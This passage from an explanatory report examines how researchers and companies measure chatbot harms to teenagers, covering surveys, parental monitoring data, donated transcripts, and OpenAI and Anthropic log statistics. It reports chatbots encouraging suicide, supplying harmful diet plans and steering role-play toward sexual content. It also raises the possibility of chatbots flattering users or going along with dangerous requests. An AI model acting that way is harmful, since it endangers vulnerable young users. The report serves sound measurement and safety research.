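The school studies can't show how many young people harmed by chatbots are missing from Pew's or RAND's samples, but recruiting through parents might exclude several groups. Some teenagers in care have no parent who could join a panel. A parent in constant conflict with a teenager may not pass on an invitation, and the teenager may refuse it because it came from the parent. A girl whose parents have banned Character.AI might also decline because she expects them to see her answers.

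Recruiting through parents could also lead to an overcount. If an invitation mentions AI, a mother who has just found disturbing messages on her son's phone may be especially keen to take part. The direction of the bias is therefore uncertain, although the school studies suggest an undercount is more likely for risky behaviour.

Common Sense Media's March survey, which recruited through families, found far fewer chatbot users than the JED Foundation's survey in schools. The recruitment method may be one reason, but there are other possible explanations.

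Pollsters could look for nonresponse bias in data they already have. Ipsos sent reminders to parents who hadn't responded, so Pew could compare teenagers whose parents replied at once with those whose parents needed several reminders. If the second group used chatbots more for emotional support, teenagers whose parents never replied might use them for it even more. This would only be a clue, because families that respond late may not resemble those that never respond.

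### What parents know

Some surveys ask parents about their children's experiences instead. Parents can describe children who are too young for a questionnaire, and they sometimes discover things that a teenager wouldn't admit. But they miss much ordinary chatbot use. According to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*, 51% of parents in Pew's survey said their teenager used chatbots, compared with 64% of the teenagers. About four in ten parents talked to their teenager about chatbot use.

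The 13-point gap understates how often parents are wrong. Out of every 100 teenagers, 64 said they used chatbots, and at most 51 of those 64 had a parent who reported it. So at least 13 of the 64, or one in five, had a parent who did not. The number is higher if some parents said yes when their teenager said no.

Parents are likely to know even less about private conversations. In RAND's second survey, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. If parents learned of this use only from their children, a survey of parents would detect at most 16.4% of it, giving a rate of about 3% instead of the 19.2% that RAND found among young people. The actual gap may be smaller, because some parents find out in other ways and RAND's respondents included adults up to 21,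 who may have less reason to tell their parents.

Parents also notice different things than teenagers do. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops et al., 2026) compared 1,489 posts about AI companions in two Reddit forums for teenagers with 139 posts in six forums for parents. An AI model sorted the posts by subject, and the researchers checked a sample of its work against human coding.

| What the post discusses | Teenager forums | Parenting forums |
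|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues explain the pattern by what a parent can see from outside the conversation. Parents can notice hours of late-night chatting without reading the messages, and sexual messages stand out when a parent opens the chat. A conversation about a fight with a friend doesn't stand out in either way, so parents may not notice how much a child relies on a chatbot for comfort. Teenagers also complained about the body ideals that chatbots promoted, which the parents' posts didn't mention. The parents of the swimmer in the earlier example could easily read her diet plan and see only sports advice.

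These percentages are shares of posts, and the parents and teenagers who wrote them weren't related. A parent is probably more likely to post after finding something shocking. The 47% is only 65 posts, so it is weak evidence of how many children see sexual content. But the explanation is plausible. If it is right, a survey of parents would detect a larger share of sexual conversations than of emotional ones, and parents would report a different mix of harms than their children would, as well as a different total.

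Parents and specialists may also disagree about what counts as a warning sign. Berkane and colleagues cite research in which parents rated single events, such as a mention of suicide or flirting, as high risk, while experts in child development looked for patterns over time. A parent's report can still reveal a serious case that nobody else recorded. One parent in the Reddit sample had found messages encouraging suicide in a daughter's chat history. Monitoring apps, covered in the next section, let parents see more, but parents still have to choose to install them.

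### Protecting minors without losing them

Parents have good reason to want a say in this research, because questions about suicide or sexual messages may upset a child and leaked answers could embarrass the family. Signed consent ensures a parent has agreed, but other procedures also let parents refuse.

In the United States, an ethics board can waive active consent for research with minimal risk. *Teen Dating Violence Victimization* describes such a waiver from the University of Illinois for a survey of pupils at six high schools, granted partly because the risk was low and the study needed a large and representative sample. For *Family Violence, Sibling, and Peer Aggression During Adolescence*, researchers sent parents letters describing the study and let them withdraw their child. But federal law requires active consent for school surveys that use Department of Education money, oblige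 pupils to take part and cover certain protected subjects.

Schools already use passive consent for sensitive questions. The *Passive Parental Permission Form* (2025) from Woodsville High School in New Hampshire describes a 35-minute health survey on physical and sexual violence, drug use and sexual behaviour. Asking pupils whether a chatbot had ever sent them sexual messages would hardly be more intrusive.

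Consent practices vary elsewhere. Koning and van der Rijst report that European privacy rules have led ethics boards to press for active consent. In Britain, however, the SMART Schools Study asked pupils about mental health if they agreed and their parents had not opted out. *Safeguarding in adolescent mental health research* explains that the researchers expected no adverse effects from the study itself and cites evidence that asking about suicide doesn't cause distress. The researchers still prepared safeguards and ways to communicate with pupils and parents.

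Shaw and colleagues combined both types of consent. They asked parents for a signature, then wrote again after two weeks to those who hadn't replied to say they would take silence as agreement. 7% of parents refused, and 91% of the pupils with permission completed the survey, which is about 85% of the year group. Signed consent alone would have kept about 30%.

An opt-out protects families only if parents receive the letter. CalSCHLS's *Parental Consent*, guidance for California's school surveys, advises against handing the forms to pupils, who may not take them home, and suggests mailing them or using electronic forms instead. *Observational research with adolescents* proposes asking parents to confirm they have received the information, and recommends passive (opt-out) consent only when the risk of discomfort is not high.

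The risk seems modest for most pupils. Shaw and colleagues cite a study in which 4.4% often felt upset while answering questions on subjects such as suicidal behaviour and abuse. Pupils without signed parental consent were no more likely to feel upset than the others.

School surveys miss pupils who are absent, excluded or taught at home, and classmates sitting nearby may discourage honest answers. If a pupil reports in an anonymous survey that a chatbot is urging her to kill herself, researchers can't contact her or her parents. Recording names would allow them to help, but the French results suggest that many of the pupils who most need help would then refuse to take part. Shaw and colleagues instead gave every pupil details of confidential help at the end of the survey, whatever they had reported.

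## Records from parental monitoring apps

A parental monitoring app can record what a child types to a chatbot, so researchers don't have to rely on the child's memory or honesty. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed the messages of 3,363 US children and teenagers whose parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring app, on the children's phones or tablets. Violence and sexual role-play each came up in 15% of their daily chatbot records. These are shares of days, not of children, and the records include the children's messages but not the chatbots' replies.

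### How the researchers sorted the messages

Aura offers an optional on-screen keyboard that records what a child types in each app. The researchers used keystrokes recorded from January to September 2025 in 88 apps whose main purpose is conversation with an AI. They grouped the text into *user-app-days*, each containing everything one child typed into one app on one day. A girl who uses ChatGPT and Character.AI on Monday and ChatGPT again on Tuesday contributes three. The sample contains 42,355 user-app-days.

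Using a day as the unit keeps most conversations in one piece, but it doesn't show how much of the conversation a theme took up. A day was labeled with a theme if the theme appeared even once, so one violent sentence counted as much as an evening of torture scenes. The median app-day had six messages and the longest had 2,865.

The researchers first wrote a codebook of 11 themes, drawn partly from Common Sense Media's description of how teenagers use AI and partly from reading the messages. They added violence after noticing how often it came up. Two people then labelled 200 records each, including 40 in common. They agreed on 80% of those 40 records, and on 96.1% of the yes-or-no decisions about each theme. The second figure overstates how well they agreed, because most themes are absent on most days and coders will often agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, averaged 0.704 out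 of 1. Forty records are also very few. If violence was as common in them as in the full data, only about six contained any.

The coders settled their disagreements, which left 360 labelled records for testing a language model from OpenAI. The model then labelled all 42,355 app-days. Its macro-F1 score on the test records was 0.807. An F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged days that really contain the theme:

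F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

"Macro" means the score is an average in which every theme counts equally. The score therefore doesn't show how well the model recognised violence in particular, or whether it flagged too many or too few days, which is also a problem with company logs.

### From days to children

A few heavy users can produce most of the days in a dataset like this one. Suppose that 90 children produce five app-days each and another ten produce 55 each, for a total of 1,000. If three of the heavy users write something violent on 50 days each, 3% of the children account for all 150 violent days, which are 15% of the total. But the same 15% could come from all 100 children, if half of them wrote something violent on one day and half on two.

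Use in the Aura sample was just as uneven. The median child had four app-days, the mean was 12.6, and one child had 364. The less active half of the children produced at most 16% of all app-days. But Maheux and colleagues also counted how many children had each theme, and for violence the share of children was higher than the share of app-days. The last column below divides each theme's app-days by the number of children who had at least one app-day with that theme.

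| Theme | Share of app-days | Share of users, at least once | App-days per user with the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as a tool, such as for homework or questions | 62.2% | 83.1% | 9.4 |
| Violence | 15.3% | 20.9% | 9.2 |
| Sexual role-play | 15.1% | 16.2% | 11.8 |
| Other role-play, neither sexual nor romantic | 8.8% | 18.5% | 6.0 |
| Romantic role-play | 8.4% | 14.8% | 7.1 |
| Friend-like conversation | 6.2% | 25.3% | 3.1 |
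| Requests for sexual information or images | 3.2% | 15.7% | 2.6 |
| Support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 3.1% | 12.4% | 3.1 |
| Practice for social situations | 3.0% | 15.4% | 2.4 |
| Support with anger or frustration | 1.5% | 8.2% | 2.3 |

The share of users is higher than the share of app-days for every theme because a child needs only one such day to count. The 544 children who took part in sexual role-play did so on an average of 11.8 app-days, almost three times as many as the median child spent on chatbots for any purpose. That average may combine a few extreme users with many who tried it once. Almost as many children, 527, asked for sexual information or images, but role-play occurred on nearly five times as many app-days because children returned to it more often.

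Maheux and colleagues call emotional support relatively infrequent. It looks rare if we count days but fairly common if we count children, since one user in eight had sought support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness at least once. The number of children matters more than the number of days for a harm that one bad reply could cause, but repeated use matters more for dependence.

Some children appear in the data on only one day and others for most of the nine months, so the user percentages aren't nine-month prevalence rates. The chance of wrongly counting a child as a case also rises with the number of days recorded. If the model wrongly flags 1% of non-violent days, that chance is 4% for a child with four such days and 63% for a child with 100.

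These percentages cover only children who used a chatbot app. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) found that 31.9% of 6,488 children monitored with Aura had used an AI app between September 2024 and April 2025. If the same share applies to the later study, about 7% of all the children monitored in that study wrote something violent to a chatbot and about 5% took part in sexual role-play. These are rough estimates because the two studies cover different months and detect use in slightly different ways.

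The earlier paper also found very uneven use. Users averaged 2.37 minutes a day on AI apps, but the median was 11 seconds, and the heaviest user averaged nearly three hours.

### What counts as violent or sexual

The violence theme covers any message that describes killing, shooting, punching, hitting or slapping, including in fiction. One example the researchers made up for it is a story in which the narrator blocks a punch. The theme therefore includes both superhero battles and serious threats against classmates. The theme for requests for sexual material is just as mixed. Its examples include a request for a picture of a naked girl and the question "What is a condom?", which is a sensible thing for a teenager to ask.

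Violence and sexual role-play often occurred on the same day in the same app. These could be separate scenes, such as a sword fight in the afternoon and a sex scene at night. But the researchers also report seeing high rates of explicit, violent sexual role-play while coding the data, so some scenes contained both.

### Differences by age and app

Younger children used chatbots less as tools. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, 80% of app-days involved tool use and 6% to 8% involved violence. In the age groups under 12, 47% to 53% of app-days involved tool use, 15% to 24% involved violence, and 11% to 19% involved sexual role-play.

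The percentages for young children are based on small samples. 429 users were recorded as under 12, and the 98 recorded as under ten had 765 app-days in total. A single child as active as the one with 364 app-days would account for almost half of that total.

Some of the ages are also wrong. The records include eight one-year-olds, who are presumably too young to type to a chatbot. Parents may enter the wrong year of birth, or a parent or older sibling may use the child's device. If a teenager's romantic role-play is recorded under a six-year-old brother's name, it will look more common among young children than it is.

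Parents may also monitor young children and teenagers for different reasons. *The Only Place I Feel Understood*, a small survey about social media, found that 67.3% of caregivers of 11- to 14-year-olds used parental controls, compared with 41.2% of caregivers of 15- to 20-year-olds. Parents who monitor a sixteen-year-old are therefore a more unusual group than those who monitor a younger child. Maheux and colleagues suggest that young children who already take risks may be more likely to be monitored, and that older ones may be better at avoiding monitoring, for example by using a friend's phone. Either would exaggerate the age difference.

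Children commonly used apps sold for companionship, such as Character.AI, PolyBuzz and CHAI, for conversations involving role-play and violence, and used general-purpose apps mostly as tools. But ChatGPT was so popular that it had many users for nearly every purpose. More than 450 of the 852 children who talked to a chatbot as a friend did so on ChatGPT, as did more than 250 of the 417 who sought support with sadness or anxiety. A study limited to companion apps could miss over half of the children who confide in a chatbot.

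### What the keystrokes miss

The most serious gap is that the records leave out the chatbot's replies, and nobody can identify a harmful interaction without them. If the swimmer in the earlier example had Aura on her phone, her request for a quick way to lose weight would probably count as tool use, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot gave her a starvation diet or a warning. They also couldn't tell whether a child or a chatbot had steered a story towards sex, and they didn't measure what happened to the children afterwards.

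Much of the children's own use is missing too:

- anything typed in a web browser, on a computer or on a school's device
- spoken conversations
- chatbots inside other apps, including those of Snapchat and Meta
- anything typed while the Aura keyboard was off
- all use by children whose parents don't buy monitoring

Of the 3,363 users, 98.6% had Apple devices and only 41 had Android ones, so researchers can infer almost nothing about children with Android phones. The subscription cost between $99 and $199 a year, which may exclude poorer families. Aura collected no information on sex, ethnicity or income, so researchers can't weight the sample to match the population.

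Maheux and colleagues argue that their figures are probably too low, because the children had unusually watchful parents and could switch off the keyboard before an explicit conversation. Both points are reasonable, but parents may also buy monitoring because a child is already in trouble, which would raise the figures. Surveys that reach children through their parents have a similar selection problem. Leaving out homework done on computers could also raise the figures. In their earlier paper, Maheux and colleagues suggest that children may use browsers more for schoolwork and phone apps more for companionship or risky conversations. If the children in the later study had another 42,355 days of chatbot use on computers, all of it for homework, the share of days with violence would fall from 15% to less than 8%, although the same 702 children would be involved.

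Aura also has a commercial interest in the results. Six of the nine authors worked for the company, and two of them held shares in it. The lead author works at the University of North Carolina, and the paper reports the reassuring finding about tool use first. But outsiders can't check the coding against the original messages, which the researchers keep private to protect the children.

### Aura's figures in the press

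Seven months before the paper, Aura (2025) reported in *State of the Youth* that children use AI for companionship 42% of the time, and that about 37% of those interactions involve violence. Multiplying these figures gives 15.5%, almost the same as the paper's 15.3% of app-days. Aura's press release describes a dataset of more than 3,000 children and more than 42,000 days, so the two publications almost certainly share their data.

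Aura's figure for violence and the paper's differ mainly in the denominator. The paper has no "companionship" category, so Aura presumably made one by combining role-play, friendly conversation and emotional support. Leaving homework and other practical uses out of the total makes violence look more than twice as common.

Journalists then reported shares of use as shares of children. Harrison Dupré, in *The Things Young Kids Are Using AI for Are Absolutely Horrifying*, wrote that 42% of minors had turned to AI for companionship and that 37% of those children had violent conversations. The Week's *The dark side of how kids are using AI* repeated both claims. Axios' *AI companions* (2025) described the device records as children's answers to a survey, which would be prone to different errors.

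| Denominator | Share with violence |
|---|---|
| Companionship use, in Aura's report | 37% |
| All app-days | 15% |
| Chatbot app users, at least once | 21% |
| All monitored children, at least once (rough estimate) | 7% |

The press version implies that 15.5% of all minors had violent conversations with chatbots. That is lower than the paper's figure of 21% for chatbot users but about twice the rough estimate for all monitored children.

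Aura (2026) later made a similar mistake in a press release about the paper, reporting that 62% of children use AI as a tool. That figure is the share of app-days, and the share of children was 83%.

The highest figures for particular ages also cover only companionship. Aura found violence in 44% of 11-year-olds' companionship conversations. This is consistent with the paper's 15% to 24% of all app-days for children under 12 if companionship made up between a third and just over half of 11-year-olds' AI use.

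An earlier Aura report, *Kids and AI* (2025), is harder to reconcile with the paper. It gives an average of 163 words per message to companion apps, compared with 12 per text to a friend. In the paper, which also covers companion apps, the median message was about seven words long, and the highest average was 124. The earlier report uses different samples, but that hardly explains an average above the paper's highest. Aura may have counted several messages as one.

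### Donated transcripts

Young people can also give researchers their chat histories, which contain both sides of the conversation. For *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 344 conversations from 15 young Americans, 11 of them aged 13 to 17. The researchers obtained consent from parents and agreement from the teenagers, then met each participant on Zoom to help them export their chats. The conversations came from ChatGPT, Character.AI, Poe, Snapchat and Meta, two of which are missing from Aura's data. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025) describes what seems to be the same collection, but attributes all 344 conversations to 11 participants.

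Yu and colleagues divided the conversations into 3,999 short exchanges and labelled 918 of them, or 23%, unsafe. Because they could read the replies, they could tell whether a chatbot introduced a sexual theme or went along with the user's. But their list of 91 risks is broad enough to include giving relationship advice.

The 23% is not an estimate for teenagers in general. Participants chose which parts of their history to share, and they may have held back the most embarrassing conversations or picked the most interesting ones. The sample is also smaller than the number of exchanges suggests, because the exchanges came from so few people. If three of 15 randomly chosen teenagers had had a harmful interaction, the estimated rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 48%. Collecting more messages from the same 15 teenagers would barely narrow that interval.

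Other collections from minors are no larger. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), 11 people aged 13 to 21 donated 253 Character.AI conversations, which the researchers used in interviews. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, points out that gathering donated transcripts can be slow and expensive. But for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users obtained their records under European data protection law and donated 825,000 interactions.

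Researchers can introduce further selection when they clean the data. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) began with 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI but kept only 145, because the researchers removed very short conversations and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. Those exclusions suited a study of how chatbots respond to vulnerable people, but they would remove much of the role-play that is common in Aura's records.

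A better study of minors would invite a random sample and ask for complete exports. Teenagers should still be able to remove conversations, but the researchers could record how many each one removed and ask for a general reason, such as "sexual" or "about my family". Selective sharing would be a small problem if most teenagers removed nothing, and if many removed sexual conversations, the researchers would at least know that they had undercounted those.

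## What companies can count in their own logs

The companies that run chatbots hold both sides of the conversation for all their users, including teenagers whose parents would never agree to a survey. Aura's records, by contrast, lack the chatbots' replies, and donated transcripts come from very few people. In October 2025 OpenAI used its records to estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent in a given week. The estimate covers users of all ages and doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot harmed.

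### From conversations to a percentage

To calculate such a rate, a company first defines the category. It then runs a classifier over many conversations, has people read a sample to see how often the classifier is right, and divides the number of flagged users or messages by the total.

A sixteen-year-old might type "I don't want to be here any more" halfway through a conversation about a school trip. The company has to decide whether a remark this vague counts as suicidal. A classifier that reads each message separately may flag it, while one that reads the whole conversation may treat it as a complaint about the trip. Two human reviewers could also disagree.

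OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for three categories.

| Category | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

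Some users show signs of more than one problem, so adding the three user rates would count them more than once. Between 0.15% and 0.37% of users show signs of at least one.

The two suicide rates use different definitions. A user who only hints at suicide adds to the message rate but not to the user rate. The share of users with any sign of suicidal thinking is therefore probably higher than 0.15%, but OpenAI didn't publish it.

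These small percentages can still represent many people. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, from October 2026, reports 1.2 billion ChatGPT users. If all of them were active weekly and the rate hadn't changed, 0.15% would be 1.8 million people a week.

### How small errors distort a small rate

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

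An investigator who knows a classifier's error rates can correct for them. With the terms that contain the true share collected, the earlier formula for the observed share becomes:

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the *Rogan-Gladen correction*. It is the same correction used earlier for survey answers, written with specificity instead of the false-positive rate. The divisor measures how much better the classifier is than guessing. If the classifier flagged people by coin toss, the divisor would be zero and the flagged share would contain no information about the true share.

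Suppose that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent and the classifier's sensitivity is 80%. Of a million users, 1,500 are true cases, and the classifier detects 1,200 of them. The number of false alarms depends on its specificity.

| Specificity | Users flagged per million | Flagged share | True cases among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 1,300 | 0.13% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 2,200 | 0.22% | 55% |
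| 99.5% | 6,190 | 0.62% | 19% |
| 99% | 11,190 | 1.12% | 11% |

Even a classifier that is right about 99.5% of non-cases would make the problem look four times as common as it is.

OpenAI hasn't published its classifier's sensitivity or specificity, or explained whether the 0.15% is the raw share of users flagged or a corrected figure. If it is the raw share, the classifier's false-positive rate is at most about 0.15%. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, for example, would flag about 0.5% of users even if none of them were suicidal.

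Even within that limit, the true share could vary widely. If the classifier detects 80% of cases, a flagged share of 0.15% implies a true share of 0.18% at a specificity of 99.99%, 0.06% at 99.9%, and zero at 99.85%. If it detects only 40% of cases but raises no false alarms, the true share would be 0.38%.

These error rates are per user, so a classifier that judges each conversation separately has to make far fewer errors per conversation. If a user has 20 conversations a week and the errors are independent, the classifier can wrongly flag only about one conversation in 20,000 to keep the weekly false-positive rate at 0.1%. As in Aura's records, heavy users are also more likely to be wrongly flagged, which could make heavy use look more closely linked to distress than it is.

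Human reviewers can easily estimate the classifier's precision by reading a few hundred flagged conversations and counting the real cases. Sensitivity is much harder to estimate because the missed cases are scattered among the users whom the classifier did not flag. At a specificity of 99.9%, the classifier in the example misses 300 cases among roughly 998,000 unflagged users. If reviewers read the conversations of 10,000 of these users, picked at random, they would expect to find three missed cases. A count of three is compatible with about 60 to 875 missed cases per million users, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 58% to 95%.

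The company can narrow that range by having reviewers read more of the conversations that came close to being flagged. But they would still miss a teenager who expresses suicidal intent in slang or through a fictional character if the classifier scores such conversations very low.

### Distress and bad replies

The 0.15% counts what users wrote, not what ChatGPT replied. A boy who tells ChatGPT that he plans to kill himself is counted whether it persuades him to call a helpline or helps him write a note. He may also have been suicidal for months before he opened the app. To count harmful interactions, a company also needs to know how many of these users received a bad reply:

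share of users with this kind of harmful interaction = share of users in distress × share of those users who received a bad reply

If 1,500 users in a million are in distress, there are 15 harmful interactions when 1% of them receive a bad reply and 300 when 20% do.

OpenAI estimates that an October 2025 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, cut replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its guidelines by 65% compared with the August version. It did not publish how common such replies were. Suppose each of the 1,500 distressed users per million gets one reply. If 40% of those replies were bad before the update, the number of users who got a bad reply fell from 600 to 210 per million. If 4% were bad, it fell from 60 to 21. Both are 65% reductions, and nothing in the announcement indicates which is more likely.

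Even a rate of bad replies would not show how many users get one, because most users get several replies. If 2% of replies are bad and a distressed user gets 20 replies, the chance of at least one bad reply is 33%, assuming each is equally risky. The share of users who get a bad reply could be much lower if the bad replies were concentrated in a few long conversations.

OpenAI's test scores can't replace the missing rate. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model followed the guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so the remaining 9% can't be read as the share of suicidal users who get a bad reply. OpenAI repeats the warning for its later GPT-5.6 model, which it tested without the finished product's additional safeguards.

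The measured improvement also depends on the method. For conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the failure rate on the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. In real conversations, the estimated reduction was 65%. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from an older one, GPT-4o. These results can all be correct, because the conversations and the older models differed, but no single figure is the improvement in safety.

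The clinicians often disagreed about which replies were bad. OpenAI reports that they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. These figures concern the quality of replies, not whether a user was suicidal, so they don't measure the accuracy of the 0.15%. They also include agreement by chance. If each clinician rated half of the replies as undesirable, two of them would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each rated only 20% as undesirable, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

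A reply that falls short of OpenAI's guidelines may have given dangerous instructions or only left out a helpline number, so it isn't necessarily a harmful interaction either. Many harmful interactions also involve no distress that a classifier could detect. The swimmer in the earlier example was cheerful when she asked for her diet plan, so she wouldn't appear in any of OpenAI's three categories.

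### Which users are teenagers

OpenAI does not appear to have published any of the October 2025 rates by age. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, ChatGPT has about 100 million weekly users under 18. At the 0.15% rate, 150,000 of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. This assumes teenagers show such signs as often as adults, and OpenAI has given no evidence for that.

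OpenAI's published figures on teenagers mostly describe ordinary use. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that in a single week nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT to study, look things up, practise a skill or get work done. The rate of harm could still be high or low, because a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework can also ask it about suicide in the same week.

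OpenAI released its first report on teenage use in October 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, gives its main results. Teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used ChatGPT for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the conversations where ChatGPT reminded teenagers to take a break, they took one or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison group that got no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway. None of OpenAI's own figures in the story concerns distress or bad replies.

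In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which announced a version with extra protections for under-18s, OpenAI promises to measure and publish what it learns. The technical reports for its models now also include tests on self-harm, eating disorders and other subjects, judged by its standards for under-18s. These tests use difficult cases, so they can't show how often ordinary teenage users are harmed.

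To calculate a rate for teenagers, a company has to know which users are teenagers. The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth, but Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* (2026) points out that teenagers have little incentive to give their real ages. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, requires users to enter an adult's date of birth, so any fifteen-year-old who gets past that screen has claimed to be an adult.

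OpenAI also estimates users' ages. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is usually active, and patterns of use. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user discusses, and says the system can treat someone as under 18 even if they gave an adult's birthday.

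The system sometimes mistakes adults for minors and minors for adults. In *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, Keegan cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. With 100 million weekly users under 18, that would be about 12 million young people. OpenAI has continued to adjust the system, so the current error rate may be lower.

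When its age-detection system is unsure, OpenAI applies the teenage protections. This is a sensible safety rule, but it puts some adults in the teenage group. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who complained about being stuck there. These adults can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, but a teenager who has been given adult access has no reason to correct the mistake.

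To see how the two errors affect a rate, suppose that ChatGPT has a million users, 100,000 of them teenagers. In a given week, 300 teenagers (0.30%) and 900 adults (0.10%) show signs of suicidal intent, and the distress classifier makes no errors. The age system misses 12% of the teenagers and places 5% of the adults in the teenage group. That group then contains 88,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults, so about a third of its members are adults.

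| Who is in the teenage group | Cases | Users | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the teenagers | 300 | 100,000 | 0.30% |
| Age errors unrelated to distress | 309 | 133,000 | 0.23% |
| 120 of the 12,000 missed teenagers are in distress | 225 | 133,000 | 0.17% |
| 180 of the 45,000 misplaced adults are in distress | 444 | 133,000 | 0.33% |

In the second row, the number of cases is nearly right because the 45 adult cases included by mistake roughly offset the 36 teenage cases missed. But the rate is too low because the group is a third too large.

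The third and fourth rows are plausible because the age system uses topics and times of day, which may be related to distress. A sixteen-year-old who writes at three in the morning about her mother's drinking may look like an adult, while a distressed adult who writes about school may look like a teenager. So the same overall error rates can produce a measured rate well below the true one or slightly above it.

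The system also estimates an age for each account, but people sometimes share accounts. If a twelve-year-old uses her father's account, the company may count her messages as an adult's, and it counts the two of them as one user. If she later uses ChatGPT without logging in, the company has no account history from which to estimate her age and may count her as another user.

OpenAI could measure how often it misjudges users' ages by checking accounts whose owners' ages it knows. But the people who verify their age are mostly adults who want the protections removed. Parents who link their account to a teenager's could confirm more ages, though this would create another sample limited to teenagers whose parents take part, and it might leave out the teenagers whose use most resembles an adult's.

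### What only the company can see

Company records are better suited than surveys to studying rare events because they cover far more teenagers. If 0.15% of teenagers showed signs of suicidal intent to a chatbot in a given week, a survey the size of Hinduja and Patchin's would include about five of them, while a company could examine thousands. Company records also don't depend on teenagers' memory or willingness to tell a researcher, although they include only what teenagers type into that company's product.

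The large sample removes only chance error. The company also writes the definitions, chooses the classifier and decides which results to publish. OpenAI acknowledges that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop, and that later measurements may not be comparable. If it published a rate of 0.10% next year, outsiders could not tell whether fewer users were suicidal or the definition of "explicit" had become narrower. OpenAI faces lawsuits over teenage suicides, so it has an interest in how the numbers look, though nothing suggests that it has manipulated them, and it volunteered figures that were bound to attract unfavourable headlines.

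Anthropic used an automated tool, Clio, to study emotional conversations with Claude while protecting users' privacy. Claude resisted a user's request in less than 10% of coaching or counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as to avoid giving dangerous weight-loss advice. Users tended to express more positive feelings as conversations went on, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns.

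Neither result measures how often users were harmed. A low rate of resistance could mean that few users asked for anything dangerous, or that Claude went along with too much. The improvement in mood is an average, so it could hide a small group whose mood got worse. A chatbot that flatters users may also cheer them up without doing them any good. The study also can't be used to estimate a rate for teenagers, because Anthropic requires users to be adults.

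Meta could also provide counts. Semafor reports that the company will notify parents if their child discusses self-harm with its chatbot, as OpenAI already does. But the number of notifications would be a poor measure of distress because it depends on how many parents have linked accounts and how reliably the alerts work.

Outsiders can test the alerts with invented users. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teenage version launched. They discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. According to Geo News, OpenAI replied that linking the accounts can take hours and that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active. Common Sense Media, which published the assessment, answered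 that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

OpenAI could help settle this dispute, since its records should show when each account was linked and when an alert went out. But even a perfect test with invented users would show only how ChatGPT can fail, not how often real teenagers run into the failure.

### How far outsiders can check the counts

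Anthropic gave results on how people use Claude, with similar conversations grouped into clusters, to research teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The teams had about 60 days to analyse the results, and Anthropic checked that their drafts described the methods and data accurately. It also published the exact results the teams received, so other researchers can examine them.

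Anthropic had the final say on what to share, and it redacted or removed clusters that accounted for 4.28% of the reviewed conversations for Stanford, 3.85% for Oxford and 2.96% for METR. These losses would be minor in a study of common uses, such as coding, but they are about 20 to 29 times as large as a category that makes up 0.15% of conversations. Such a category could disappear, especially if sensitive conversations were more likely to be removed. Outsiders who see only grouped results also can't relabel individual conversations to find the classifier's errors.

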